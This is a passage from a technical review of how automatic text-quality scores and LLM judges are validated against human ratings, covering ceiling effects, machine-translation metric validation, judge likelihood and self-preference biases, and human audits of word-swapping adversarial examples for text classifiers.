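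The square of the 0.454 correlation is 0.21, close to the level below which automatic scores were not worth using in Arawjo's simulations. Even that figure overstates how well the score would work as a filter, because a filter usually handles the output of a single generator. One of the four programs was much more fluent than the others, with an average rating of 2.22 against 1.30 to 1.51, so a score can correlate better with the ratings just by separating that program's sentences from the rest. Within a single program's output, SLOR's correlation was between 0.26 and 0.36. The correlation for ROUGE-L with several references ranged from 0.01 to 0.47, so it was useful for some programs and worthless for another.

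Some of the disagreement came from the human ratings. Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa of 0.34 even after partial credit for near misses, and raters sometimes confused fluency with content. For "In Forster's A Passage to India is created", at least one rater gave the highest mark for fluency and the lowest for content, while another did the opposite, so no fluency score could match both.

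Kann and colleagues raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.594 by combining ROUGE-L and a version of SLOR in a model trained on 500 human-rated outputs to predict fluency. This method requires both human ratings and several references for each text, which few teams have for newly generated data.

### When nearly every text gets top marks

Correlation is only meaningful if the ratings and scores vary. If people and a program both give 5 out of 5 to all 100 texts in a sample, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If each gives one text a 4 and the rest a 5, the correlation is 1 if the 4s are for the same text and −0.01 if they are for different texts. One or two texts determine the result, even though people and the program agree on at least 98 of the 100.

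The same problem appears in a milder form whenever quality becomes more uniform. Suppose that human ratings and automatic scores both equal a text's true quality plus an independent random error with a variance of 1. If true quality has a variance of 4, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If a better generator reduces the variance in true quality to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the raters and the program are as accurate as before. A low correlation on good texts is therefore weak evidence that a score is bad, and a score that correlates highly with ratings on very mixed texts may still not work on good ones.

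Grammar scores for current generators are often at the top of the scale. In *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (Inoshita and Harada, 2025), GPT-4.1-mini wrote 3,500 short texts expressing emotions such as joy and fear, each in the voice of an invented person. GPT-4o graded the texts, and the mean for grammaticality was 5.00 out of 5. Even allowing for rounding, at most one text in 200 can have lost a point, so the score is almost useless for deciding which texts people should read. It also doesn't measure agreement with people, since language models both wrote and graded the texts.

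Perfect grammar did not make the texts good training data. Inoshita and Harada used the same method to write 3,000 texts in the style of tweets and trained a classifier on them to recognize six emotions. It was right on 35.9% of real tweets, compared with 56.8% for a classifier trained on real tweets. The gap could be because some texts express the wrong emotion or because their style differs from that of real tweets, and a grammar score would detect neither problem.

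Human ratings can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) built 400 examples to test whether models wrongly infer "the carpenter built a gazebo" from "the carpenter was building a gazebo". Three native speakers rated the grammar of the sentences, giving a mean of 4.63 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Ma and Miyao did not report correlation or kappa between the raters, because both need variation. They reported instead that two raters were within one point of each other 99.8% of the time.

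That figure is weak evidence of agreement because the mean and standard deviation imply that nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5. Two people who each picked 5 at random 63% of the time and 4 otherwise would always be within one point of each other, though they would give the same rating to only 53% of the sentences. The ratings support the claim that the grammar was good on average, but they don't show whether the raters could agree on which sentences were worse.

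Automatic scores are also less useful for comparing texts when most of them get the top score. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) generated 200 questions about recent news to test whether AI assistants search the web when they need to. GPT-5 mini graded each question's relevance to a fact in its source article, and the filter kept questions that scored at least 8 out of 10. In the final set of 200, 190 questions scored 10, nine scored 9 and one scored 8. This score measures relevance, not fluency, but it has the same weakness because it cannot rank the 190 questions with the same grade. Pathirage and Srijomkwan concluded that the filter "screens out little" and did not treat it as evidence of high quality beyond basic relevance.

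To get around the problem, Kann and colleagues also reported the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the human ratings and the best straight-line prediction from the score. This measure can also mislead, because the error is small when the ratings vary little. SLOR's error was 0.161 for a program whose fluency ratings barely varied and 0.307 for one whose ratings varied widely, although its correlation was higher for the second program. Predicting the average rating for every sentence from the first program would have given an error of about 0.17, so the error is best compared with that baseline. Another way around the problem is to add deliberately damaged texts to the sample, but the correlation then depends largely on how badly they are damaged.

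### How a score that ignores the source can pass validation

Even when quality varies widely, the method of comparing scores with human ratings can favour fluency over meaning. The clearest evidence comes from machine translation, where the annual WMT conference runs a competition for automatic scores, called metrics. Human annotators mark the errors in each translation, typically deducting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, and the organisers compare each metric with the resulting totals.

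The 2024 competition included three "sentinel" metrics as controls. Their developers trained them on past human judgments but deliberately withheld information. One of them, sentinel-cand, receives only the translation. It can learn that awkward wording tends to get low ratings, but it cannot check whether the translation means the same as the source. A sound validation method should therefore rank it well below metrics that compare the two.

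DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, ranked 26 metrics on the English–German translations in four ways:

| Validation measure | What it compares | Rank of sentinel-cand |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, counting ties | Which of two translations of the same sentence is better | 6th |
| Global correlation | All scores pooled together | 10th |
| Correlation by sentence | Translations of one sentence at a time, then averaged | 11th |
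| Pairwise difference correlation | The size of the gap between two translations of the same sentence, pooled over all sentences | 16th |

Under pairwise accuracy, sentinel-cand even beat COMET-22, an established metric that uses the source text and a human translation as well. Pairwise accuracy counts only the direction of each difference, so it gives the same credit for noticing a misplaced comma as for noticing a missing "not". Here is a constructed example with five translations of one sentence:

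| Translation | Human score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| A: no errors | 0 | 5 |
| B: one minor slip of style | −1 | 4 |
| C: two minor slips | −2 | 3 |
| D: three minor slips | −3 | 2 |
| E: very smooth, with two major errors of meaning | −10 | 6 |

The fluency score orders six of the ten pairs of translations correctly, and the four it gets wrong all involve E. Its accuracy is 60%, which is better than guessing. But its correlation with the human ratings is −0.48, because correlation also depends on the size of the gaps, and E, by far the worst translation, has the highest fluency score.

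DiIanni and Deutsch found the same pattern in the real data. For each type of error, they constructed an ideal detector that reported every error of that type and nothing else. They then compared the scores that each validation measure gave these detectors. Pairwise accuracy mostly gave higher scores to detectors of frequent errors. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of errors and 0.30 with their average severity. For their own measure, the pairwise difference correlation, the figures were 0.40 and 0.74.

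Global correlation has a different flaw, which is that a metric can rank well if its scores reflect how hard each sentence is to translate, even if they can't distinguish good translations of a sentence from bad ones. Global correlation ranked the other two sentinels 13th and 15th. One receives only the source sentence and the other only the human reference translation, so both give every translation of a sentence the same score. Similarly, a score for generated test items could correlate with human ratings across topics but be useless for choosing between two items on the same topic.

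The pairwise difference correlation avoids this by comparing only translations of the same sentence, but a single extreme score can distort it more than it would distort pairwise accuracy. DiIanni and Deutsch consider this acceptable because people can find and trim outliers. They also assume that fluency errors should count for less, which is reasonable for translation but would not suit a team testing a grammar checker. A separate test on 2023 data supports their measure without that assumption. When they entered two further rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics, their measure ranked these first and second for English–German, whereas pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

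### How the choice of systems tilts the result

Validation can also favour meaning over fluency. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) examined system-level comparisons at WMT, in which a metric ranks whole translation systems, in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*. They split the human error scores into adequacy (how well a translation conveys the source's meaning) and fluency. In 26 to 33% of the system pairs they compared, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. A metric that produces a single number can agree with only one of the two rankings for such a pair.

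The overall human score is roughly the sum of the adequacy and fluency penalties, so the overall ranking follows whichever penalty varies more across the systems. Suppose three systems have adequacy penalties of 1, 3 and 5 and fluency penalties of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The totals are 2.2, 4.1 and 6.0, so the overall ranking matches the adequacy ranking and reverses the fluency ranking. If the systems had differed mainly in fluency, the same annotators using the same rules would have produced a ranking that followed fluency.

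In the WMT data from 2023 and 2024, the variance of the adequacy penalties was about three times that of the fluency penalties (0.36 against 0.12). The overall human ranking agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96% of system pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76%. Metrics sensitive to meaning therefore have an advantage at WMT. The imbalance arises partly because annotators consider errors of meaning more serious, and partly because of which systems happened to take part.

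Shayegh and colleagues also tested perplexity under a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, as a metric. It put about 70% of system pairs in the same order as the overall human scores, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranked 12th of 13 metrics. When adequacy and fluency disagreed, it matched fluency 62% of the time. Perplexity can therefore appear to measure adequacy simply because more fluent systems also tend to be more adequate.

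To remove the accidental part of the imbalance, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the existing translations. For each source sentence, they ranked the available translations by adequacy. One artificial system received the most adequate translation of every sentence, the next the second most adequate, and so on. They then did the same for fluency and combined the two sets. In the balanced comparison, the metric CometKiwi 22 XXL fell from first place to seventh on pairwise accuracy, and a version of MetricX that they had trained rose from seventh to third.

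The method needs no new human annotation, but the artificial systems are unrealistic. No real system produces the worst available translation every time. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, argue that this distorts the validation, and they also question the aim of removing the imbalance. Nobody knows how real translation systems as a whole are distributed, so there is no neutral balance to restore. They propose to keep the real systems, give them different weights and let the user choose the balance

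β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

where both variances use the new weights. A β near 1 favours metrics that are sensitive to meaning, and a β near 0 favours those that are sensitive to fluency. The variances that Shayegh and colleagues report imply a β of about 0.88 for the Chinese–English data of 2023 and 0.69 for the English–German data of 2024, so two years of the same competition were asking for noticeably different things.

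Reweighting reduces the amount of evidence. Shayegh and Kazemi choose the most even weights that reach the target and measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four systems with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 count as 1/0.30, or about 3.3 systems. Reweighting also can't add variety that the data lack. In the 2024 Japanese–Chinese data, few systems differed mainly in fluency, so reweighting could reach only a narrow range of β.

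The effect of the balance between adequacy and fluency depends on the dataset. When Shayegh and Kazemi varied β for the Chinese–English data, versions of the leading metrics MetricX and xCOMET repeatedly changed places, but for the English–German data their order hardly changed. Even with β fixed, removing a few systems at random could still change the rankings. The same β also leads to different preferences on different datasets. They suggest writing a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent, deciding which should win, and adjusting β until the validation favours metrics that agree with those decisions.

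The same risk exists for generated datasets. If a team validates a score on generators that all label reliably but differ in how well they write, a score that measures only fluency will appear to work very well. It could then fail on a generator that writes perfectly but gets labels wrong.

### Why judges favour text they find probable

Scores that use no human-written reference have a further weakness, which extends Mutton and colleagues' concern about circularity. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) point out that such a score can be used to generate text, because a program can search for the output that the score rates highest. They did this with Prism-src, which rates a translation by its probability under a translation model. One German sentence describes a man who is not ill but has a bad hangover ("Kater", which also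 means "tomcat"). Prism-src rated a translation in which he has "one powerful cat" higher (−0.4) than the human translation (−1.6).

Deutsch and colleagues optimized outputs for three reference-free scores, two for translation and one for summarization. In every dataset, the optimized outputs scored highest on the measure they were optimized for, but they were often average or worse on measures that compare texts with human references. No one re-rated these outputs by hand, so the evidence of their low quality also comes from automatic measures. All three scores also tended to be higher for some machine output than for human writing. This tendency was weakest for COMET-QE, probably because its developers had trained it on human quality judgments. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free scores to diagnose how models behave, not to measure progress. Filtering generated text with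 such a score carries a similar risk, since it favours text that resembles the scoring model's own output.

LLM judges may have the same weakness even though they return a grade instead of a probability. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) define likelihood bias as a tendency to overrate probable texts and underrate improbable ones compared with human ratings. To measure it, they put the judge's scores and the human scores on the same scale, subtract the human score from the judge's for each text, and calculate the rank correlation between that difference and the text's log probability. The result, called the BiasScore, is 0 if overrating is unrelated to probability and 1 if it always rises with probability.

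The study used two datasets with human ratings. One contained English sentences that programs had generated from structured facts, and the other contained sentences in which programs had corrected grammatical errors. The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B.

| Task | Criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to text | Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Facts to text | Coverage of the facts | 0.40 | 0.24 |
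| Facts to text | Correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Facts to text | Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Facts to text | Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Grammar correction | Grammar | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Grammar correction | Fluency | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The judges were biased on every criterion, including relevance and coverage, which depend on the content of the input. This is a serious problem for label checks because a smooth sentence with the wrong content may get a higher content grade than it deserves. Ohi and colleagues also suggest that the bias is worse for these criteria than for those that concern only the writing. The evidence for this is mixed, since fluency had a lower BiasScore than relevance but grammar had the highest in the table.

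The measurement has two other weak points. Ohi and colleagues could not get the probabilities GPT-3.5 assigned to texts, so they used those from Llama 2 13B instead. Their formula also does not divide an output's total probability by its length, which makes short outputs look more probable. Some of the apparent bias on coverage could therefore be lenient scoring of short outputs that leave facts out.

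Ohi and colleagues propose reducing the bias by showing the judge examples of its own mistakes. Their prompt includes the eight training texts on which the bias was strongest, along with their human scores. The original prompt had contained eight randomly chosen examples. On the facts-to-text task, Llama 2's overall BiasScore fell from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, and its bias on fluency rose slightly. GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings improved more clearly, from 0.48 to 0.58. The method requires human-rated texts to choose the examples from, and the examples take up space in the prompt, which makes the method less suitable for long documents.

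These judges are now several generations old, and research on related questions with newer models suggests that probability is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, often in different languages. M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained specifically for judging in many languages, tended to prefer less surprising answers. The correlation between its preference for an answer and that answer's relative perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only 9 to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. The study didn't compare the judge with human ratings, and some of the correlation may not be bias, since right answers may simply be less surprising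 than wrong ones.

Other studies have examined whether low perplexity explains self-preference, the tendency of models to overrate their own output. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that models rated their own feedback on student work higher than human experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. It attributes this to perplexity on the basis of earlier research. Direct tests have given that explanation less support. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. If perplexity were the whole cause, this group would have had a ratio of 1, meaning no self-preference. The ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions, so perplexity clearly did not explain all the self-preference in programming but came close to doing so in health.

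In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for item quality and judge strictness. Telling a judge who had supposedly written a text did change its scores. Perplexity cannot explain that change, because the text was identical.

None of these four studies repeated Ohi and colleagues' measurement, so they do not show how large likelihood bias is in current judges. A team that has human ratings for an audit sample can use them to calculate a BiasScore for its own judge if it can get token probabilities from the judge or a similar model. Dividing the log probability by the length of the text would keep a preference for short texts from being mistaken for a preference for probable ones.

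## What people find in sentences that passed automatic checks

When people read sentences that have passed automatic checks of grammar and similarity, they often find that the meaning or the label has changed. Most of the evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are texts that a program has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Developers use them to find a classifier's weaknesses and to add to its training data. The main audits date from 2020 to 2023 and cover programs that swap single words. Large language models can now rewrite whole sentences for the same purpose, but people have audited far fewer of those rewrites.

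### How a word-swapping program makes a test case

The program starts from a labelled text that the classifier gets right, such as a film review marked "positive". It works out which words matter most to the classifier's answer and replaces one of them with a likely synonym. Many programs look for synonyms using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. Items used in similar ways have similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

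Automatic constraints rule out some word swaps. A program may require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, and set a minimum cosine similarity between the two words and between the two sentences. It keeps swapping words until the classifier's answer changes, then copies the old label to the new sentence and reports a classifier error.

Because the search stops when the classifier changes its prediction, it tends to select sentences whose correct label has changed. Suppose 10% of the sentences that satisfy the constraints need a new label. A good classifier might change its prediction on 90% of those and, wrongly, on 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would change its prediction on 90 that need a new label and 45 that don't. Two-thirds of these 135 reported errors would be false alarms, even though 90% of the sentences that satisfied the constraints didn't need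 a new label.

In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. Their judgment stayed the same for 85% of the original texts, but for only 71% of the texts that a program had constructed so that the swap would change a classifier's answer.

### Asking whether the meaning survived

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the widely used word-swapping program TextFooler, also reported a human check of the program's output. Judges compared altered texts with the originals and marked each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for 100 film reviews and 0.86 for 100 examples from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may support or contradict the other.

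Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued against asking judges whether two sentences are "similar", because people tend to say yes if most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. The researchers instead asked judges to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". They proposed that a text should pass only if its average rating was at least 4 ("agree"). Ten people rated each text, with 100 texts for each combination of program and dataset.

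TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, compared with 2.70 for an older program, GeneticAttack. On short film reviews TextFooler scored 3.37, equivalent to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 in its developers' check. The two studies used different judges and target classifiers, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But some of the swaps were plainly wrong. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and in another "hardly memorable" became "just memorable".

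Morris and colleagues also ran LanguageTool, a free grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, for example, the number of plural words following "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294. In a separate test, judges saw original and altered film reviews in random order and guessed which ones a computer had changed. They correctly identified 57% of the altered reviews and mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones.

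Morris and colleagues then tested whether stricter constraints would help. TextFooler had accepted word pairs with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5. The researchers asked people whether replacing one word in a pair with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the words' cosine similarity. Based on the results, they raised the minimum to 0.9. They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. They chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was intact. They also rejected any text in which LanguageTool found new errors, but left the search procedure unchanged.

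| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% |

Attack success is the share of texts for which the program finds an alteration that changes the classifier's answer. It fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, so most of the classifiers' apparent weakness depended on loose constraints. This does not mean that the same share of the original attacks was invalid, because a minimum of 0.9 probably rules out many good synonyms as well as bad ones. The average rating of 4 is also for a set of texts, so individual texts may have scored lower. Even at the chosen threshold, an average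 of only 5.6 of the ten judges for each text gave the most common answer.

Grammar checking contributed little to the change. On short film reviews, removing the grammar check raised attack success from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the word threshold raised it to 52.9%. LanguageTool found no new errors in the stricter program's texts, which was guaranteed because the same tool had filtered them.

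Stricter constraints also affected how useful the texts were as training data. From 9,595 short film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and the stricter version produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training set lowered a classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding the stricter version's examples raised it slightly. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack.

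### Nine methods and 378 readers

The largest of these audits followed three years later. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) pointed out that the developers of most word-swapping methods had tested their output on fewer than ten people. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 participants to assess more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine methods applied to film and business reviews. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative without knowing which had been altered. Later, participants saw altered texts next to the originals and judged whether the changes had introduced grammar errors.

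| Method | Readers gave the intended label | Readers thought a computer had altered the text | Readers saw new grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% |
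| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Readers gave the intended label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. Because a single reader makes mistakes even on unaltered reviews, the 28.1% of mismatches among altered texts overstates the share of wrong labels. If readers are right 88.8% of the time whatever the true sentiment, applying the correction for a judge's error rates to them implies that about 22% of the altered texts had reversed their sentiment. If the swaps instead left some texts with no clear sentiment, so that readers had to guess, about 44% of the texts would have to be unclear to produce the same result. Either way, a large minority of the labels were no longer reliable.

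The table also shows that grammar was a poor guide to label correctness. CLARE introduced the fewest visible grammar errors, so a team choosing by grammar alone would have picked it, but it had the joint-lowest share of correct labels. TextFooler was near the top on labels, although readers saw new errors in half its texts. Across the nine methods, the correlation between visible new errors and correct labels is 0.64, so methods with worse grammar tended to have better labels. Nine methods are too few to establish a general rule, but one plausible reason is that BAE and CLARE let a language model propose words that fit the surrounding sentence. In a film review, replacing "powerful" with "terrible" keeps the sentence grammatical but reverses its meaning.

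### Grammar checkers against human readers

LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers saw new errors in 40.6%. The 17.7% includes texts whose errors were already in the original, so the share in which LanguageTool found new errors may be even lower. One possible reason for the gap is that readers treat a badly chosen word as a grammar error. For example, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", which is grammatical but unnatural.

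Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that readers were more likely to see errors in texts they considered human-written than in those they considered computer-altered, and conclude that grammar errors do not make a text seem unnatural. This finding is harder to accept because the survey asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" meant that the text had no errors. If the researchers counted "yes" as reporting an error, the reported result would be the opposite of what readers answered.

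The other figures fit the explanation that the answers are reversed. Across the nine methods, the reported share of texts with errors when readers saw the text alone has a correlation of −0.91 with the share in which they saw new errors beside the original, although the two should rise together. The study also reports that readers saw fewer errors when more words had changed, while LanguageTool found more. If the answers are reversed, grammar errors did make readers suspicious. The 40.6% is unaffected because it comes from a different question, in which "yes" meant that the changes had introduced errors.

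The results of grammar checkers also vary greatly with the texts. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, ran LanguageTool on 170 IMDb film reviews and found an average of 10.8 errors per review before any alteration, not counting capitalization errors. SememePSO (called PSO in the table) increased the number of errors in 22% of reviews, and BAE in 92%. A filter that rejected every text with an error would have discarded most of the human-written originals. The increase in errors over the original is a more useful measure, but a text written from scratch has no original to compare with.

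### Why the audits reach different figures

Altered texts also kept their original labels much more often in Mozes and colleagues' study than in the larger study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Among the altered reviews that fooled the classifier, human judges found that 93% of TextFooler's kept their sentiment, as did 86% of GeneticAttack's and 82% each of BAE's and SememePSO's. BAE's figure is 27 points higher than in the larger study.

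Several differences in method could account for this. IMDb reviews are usually long, so a few changed words leave plenty of other evidence of what the reviewer thought, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words. Mozes and colleagues also averaged the ratings of three or four judges per text, which cancels out some mistakes. They excluded the 80 texts with the least clear sentiment, those whose average rating fell exactly in the middle of the scale. An audit of long reviews is therefore weak evidence of how the same program will perform on single sentences.

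The study also asked people to try to fool the classifier by swapping words in the same reviews. They were told to preserve the meaning and grammar, and they saw the classifier's answer after each change. Only 58% of their successful alterations kept the original sentiment, a lower share than for any of the four programs. The task itself may therefore be partly responsible, since few single-word swaps both preserve the meaning and fool a good classifier.

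At the other extreme, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96 to 99% of the attacks they analysed, across four methods, did not preserve meaning. They combined human judgments of individual word swaps with a probability calculation. This standard is much stricter than asking whether the label is still right, because one bad swap fails the whole text. If a text contained five swaps and each had an even chance of being harmless, the chance that all five were harmless would be only 3%, but the text could still be recognizably positive or negative. Label correctness is the more relevant test for a sentiment dataset, but for a task that depends on every detail, such as comparing two sentences, the stricter figure is closer to the real risk.

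### Why sentence similarity misses a changed word

All these methods were supposed to preserve meaning, and many used embeddings to enforce this. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) tested whether sentence embeddings can tell a good swap from a bad one. It replaced words with synonyms of the right sense, synonyms of a different sense, antonyms and random words, then measured the cosine similarity between each new sentence and the original. Synonyms of the wrong sense scored as high as those of the right sense, and antonyms scored almost as high. No threshold could therefore separate valid swaps from invalid ones, and many programs used a threshold of about 0.85 or lower.

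Embedding-based checks can miss a change in meaning for two reasons. First, language models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. Huang and colleagues found that the embeddings of "reject" and "accept" in BERT had a cosine similarity of 0.846, and those of "Tom" and "Jack" 0.978. "Tom" and "Jack" might be interchangeable in a film review, but not when the task is to decide whether one sentence supports another. Second, a measure that combines all the words in a sentence dilutes the effect of changing one. If one word in a 20-word sentence changes, the other 19 are identical, so the score will be high whatever the new word is.

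The similarity measure BERTScore can also stay high when a negation is lost, because it pairs each word in one text with its closest counterpart in the other, and two words can share the same counterpart. If the original contains "not" twice and the altered text only once, both can match the remaining "not", and the score hardly drops.

The sentence threshold of 0.98 that seemed to help Morris and colleagues may have worked mainly by limiting how much of a text the program could change. On short film reviews, the share of altered words fell from 18.9% to 11.1% under the stricter constraints. The word threshold also used embeddings adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart, unlike ordinary sentence embeddings.

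### What AEON found in 500 reported errors

Huang and colleagues measured how often these failures produce false alarms, and designed AEON to detect them. They used four word-level methods to alter texts from five datasets, covering sentiment, relations between pairs of sentences, and whether two questions mean the same thing. For 3,262 of the 8,000 altered texts, a classifier's answer differed from the label copied from the original text. They drew 100 of these reported errors from each dataset and asked three people to label each text and rate its naturalness and its closeness in meaning to the original.

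In 44% of the 500 cases, the label most people chose differed from the copied one, so the case was a false alarm. By the study's thresholds, 71% of the texts had changed in meaning and 57% were unnatural. Only 15% were satisfactory on both counts, which implies that 43% failed on both. Agreement on the labels was good (Fleiss' kappa 0.76). The paper reports 1,435 real software errors among the 8,000 texts, but that figure is 44% of 3,262, so it is the estimated number of false alarms. The remaining 56%, about 1,827, is the estimate for real errors.

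AEON produces two scores. To score similarity, it first splits both texts into words and punctuation marks and finds the positions where they differ. Around each changed word it takes a patch of five tokens, consisting of the word itself and two on either side. A language model turns both versions of the patch into embeddings, and AEON calculates their cosine similarity. It does the same for the two whole texts. The final score is

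similarity = 0.1 × lowest patch + 0.2 × average patch + 0.7 × whole text

The patches reduce dilution, because a changed word makes up a fifth of a patch but perhaps only a twentieth of the text. They also provide context. One program changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about a phone battery. The two words are synonyms in a legal context, and only the neighbouring words show that the legal sense is wrong here.

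AEON includes the lowest value as well as the average because one harmful swap can hide among harmless ones. Here are two constructed texts, each with two swaps:

| Swaps | Patch similarities | Lowest | Average | Whole text | AEON score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mild, one drastic | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.863 |
| Two moderate | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.883 |

The averages are identical, but AEON's threshold for sentiment texts is 0.87, so the first text fails and the second passes. Using the lowest value alone would be too strict, since a single unusual but harmless swap could fail a text regardless of the other evidence. When Huang and colleagues increased the weight of the lowest value, performance rose, levelled off and then fell as the weight approached 1. The chosen formula still puts 70% of the weight on the whole-text comparison, the part most exposed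 to dilution.

The naturalness score follows the same logic. It uses the probability that BERT gives each word when the word is hidden. The score is

naturalness = 0.6 × lowest probability + 0.4 × average probability

Suppose nine words in a ten-word sentence have a probability of 0.5 and the tenth, a badly chosen word, has 0.001. The average is 0.45, but the combined score is 0.18, below AEON's threshold of 0.21. This score, like perplexity, would penalize a correct but rare word just as heavily.

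An example from the study shows why both scores are necessary. A program replaced "powerful" with "terrible" in "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" and kept the label "positive". The naturalness score was 0.22, just high enough to pass, but the similarity score was 0.58, far below the threshold.

When Huang and colleagues kept only the cases that passed both thresholds, the false-alarm rate fell from 44% to 26.2%. Average ratings rose from 2.63 to 3.36 for preserved meaning and from 2.92 to 3.31 for naturalness. This is a substantial improvement, but more than a quarter of the remaining reports were still false alarms, so a developer would need to read them before trusting them. The results also don't include how many cases the filter discarded, so they don't show how many real errors a team would lose by using it.

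### How a correlation of 0.92 can accompany an AUC of 0.74

Huang and colleagues report that AEON's similarity score had an average correlation of 0.922 with human ratings of preserved meaning, but an average AUC of only 0.742. Given one text that had kept its meaning and one that had lost it, AEON scored the first higher about three times in four.

The two figures should not normally be this far apart. If scores and ratings both follow the usual bell curve, and half the texts count as having kept their meaning, then

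AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2)

where r is the correlation across individual texts. A correlation of 0.92 would give an AUC of about 0.95. An AUC of 0.74 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.52.

A likely explanation is that the correlation comes from averages of groups of texts. The following constructed example sorts 12 texts into three groups by their automatic score:

| Automatic score | Human ratings | Average rating |
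|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3.75 |

The correlation between the score and the three group averages is exactly 1. Across the 12 individual texts, it is 0.5. If texts rated 4 or 5 count as good, the AUC is 0.72. As in a system-level correlation, averaging removes the disagreements within each group.

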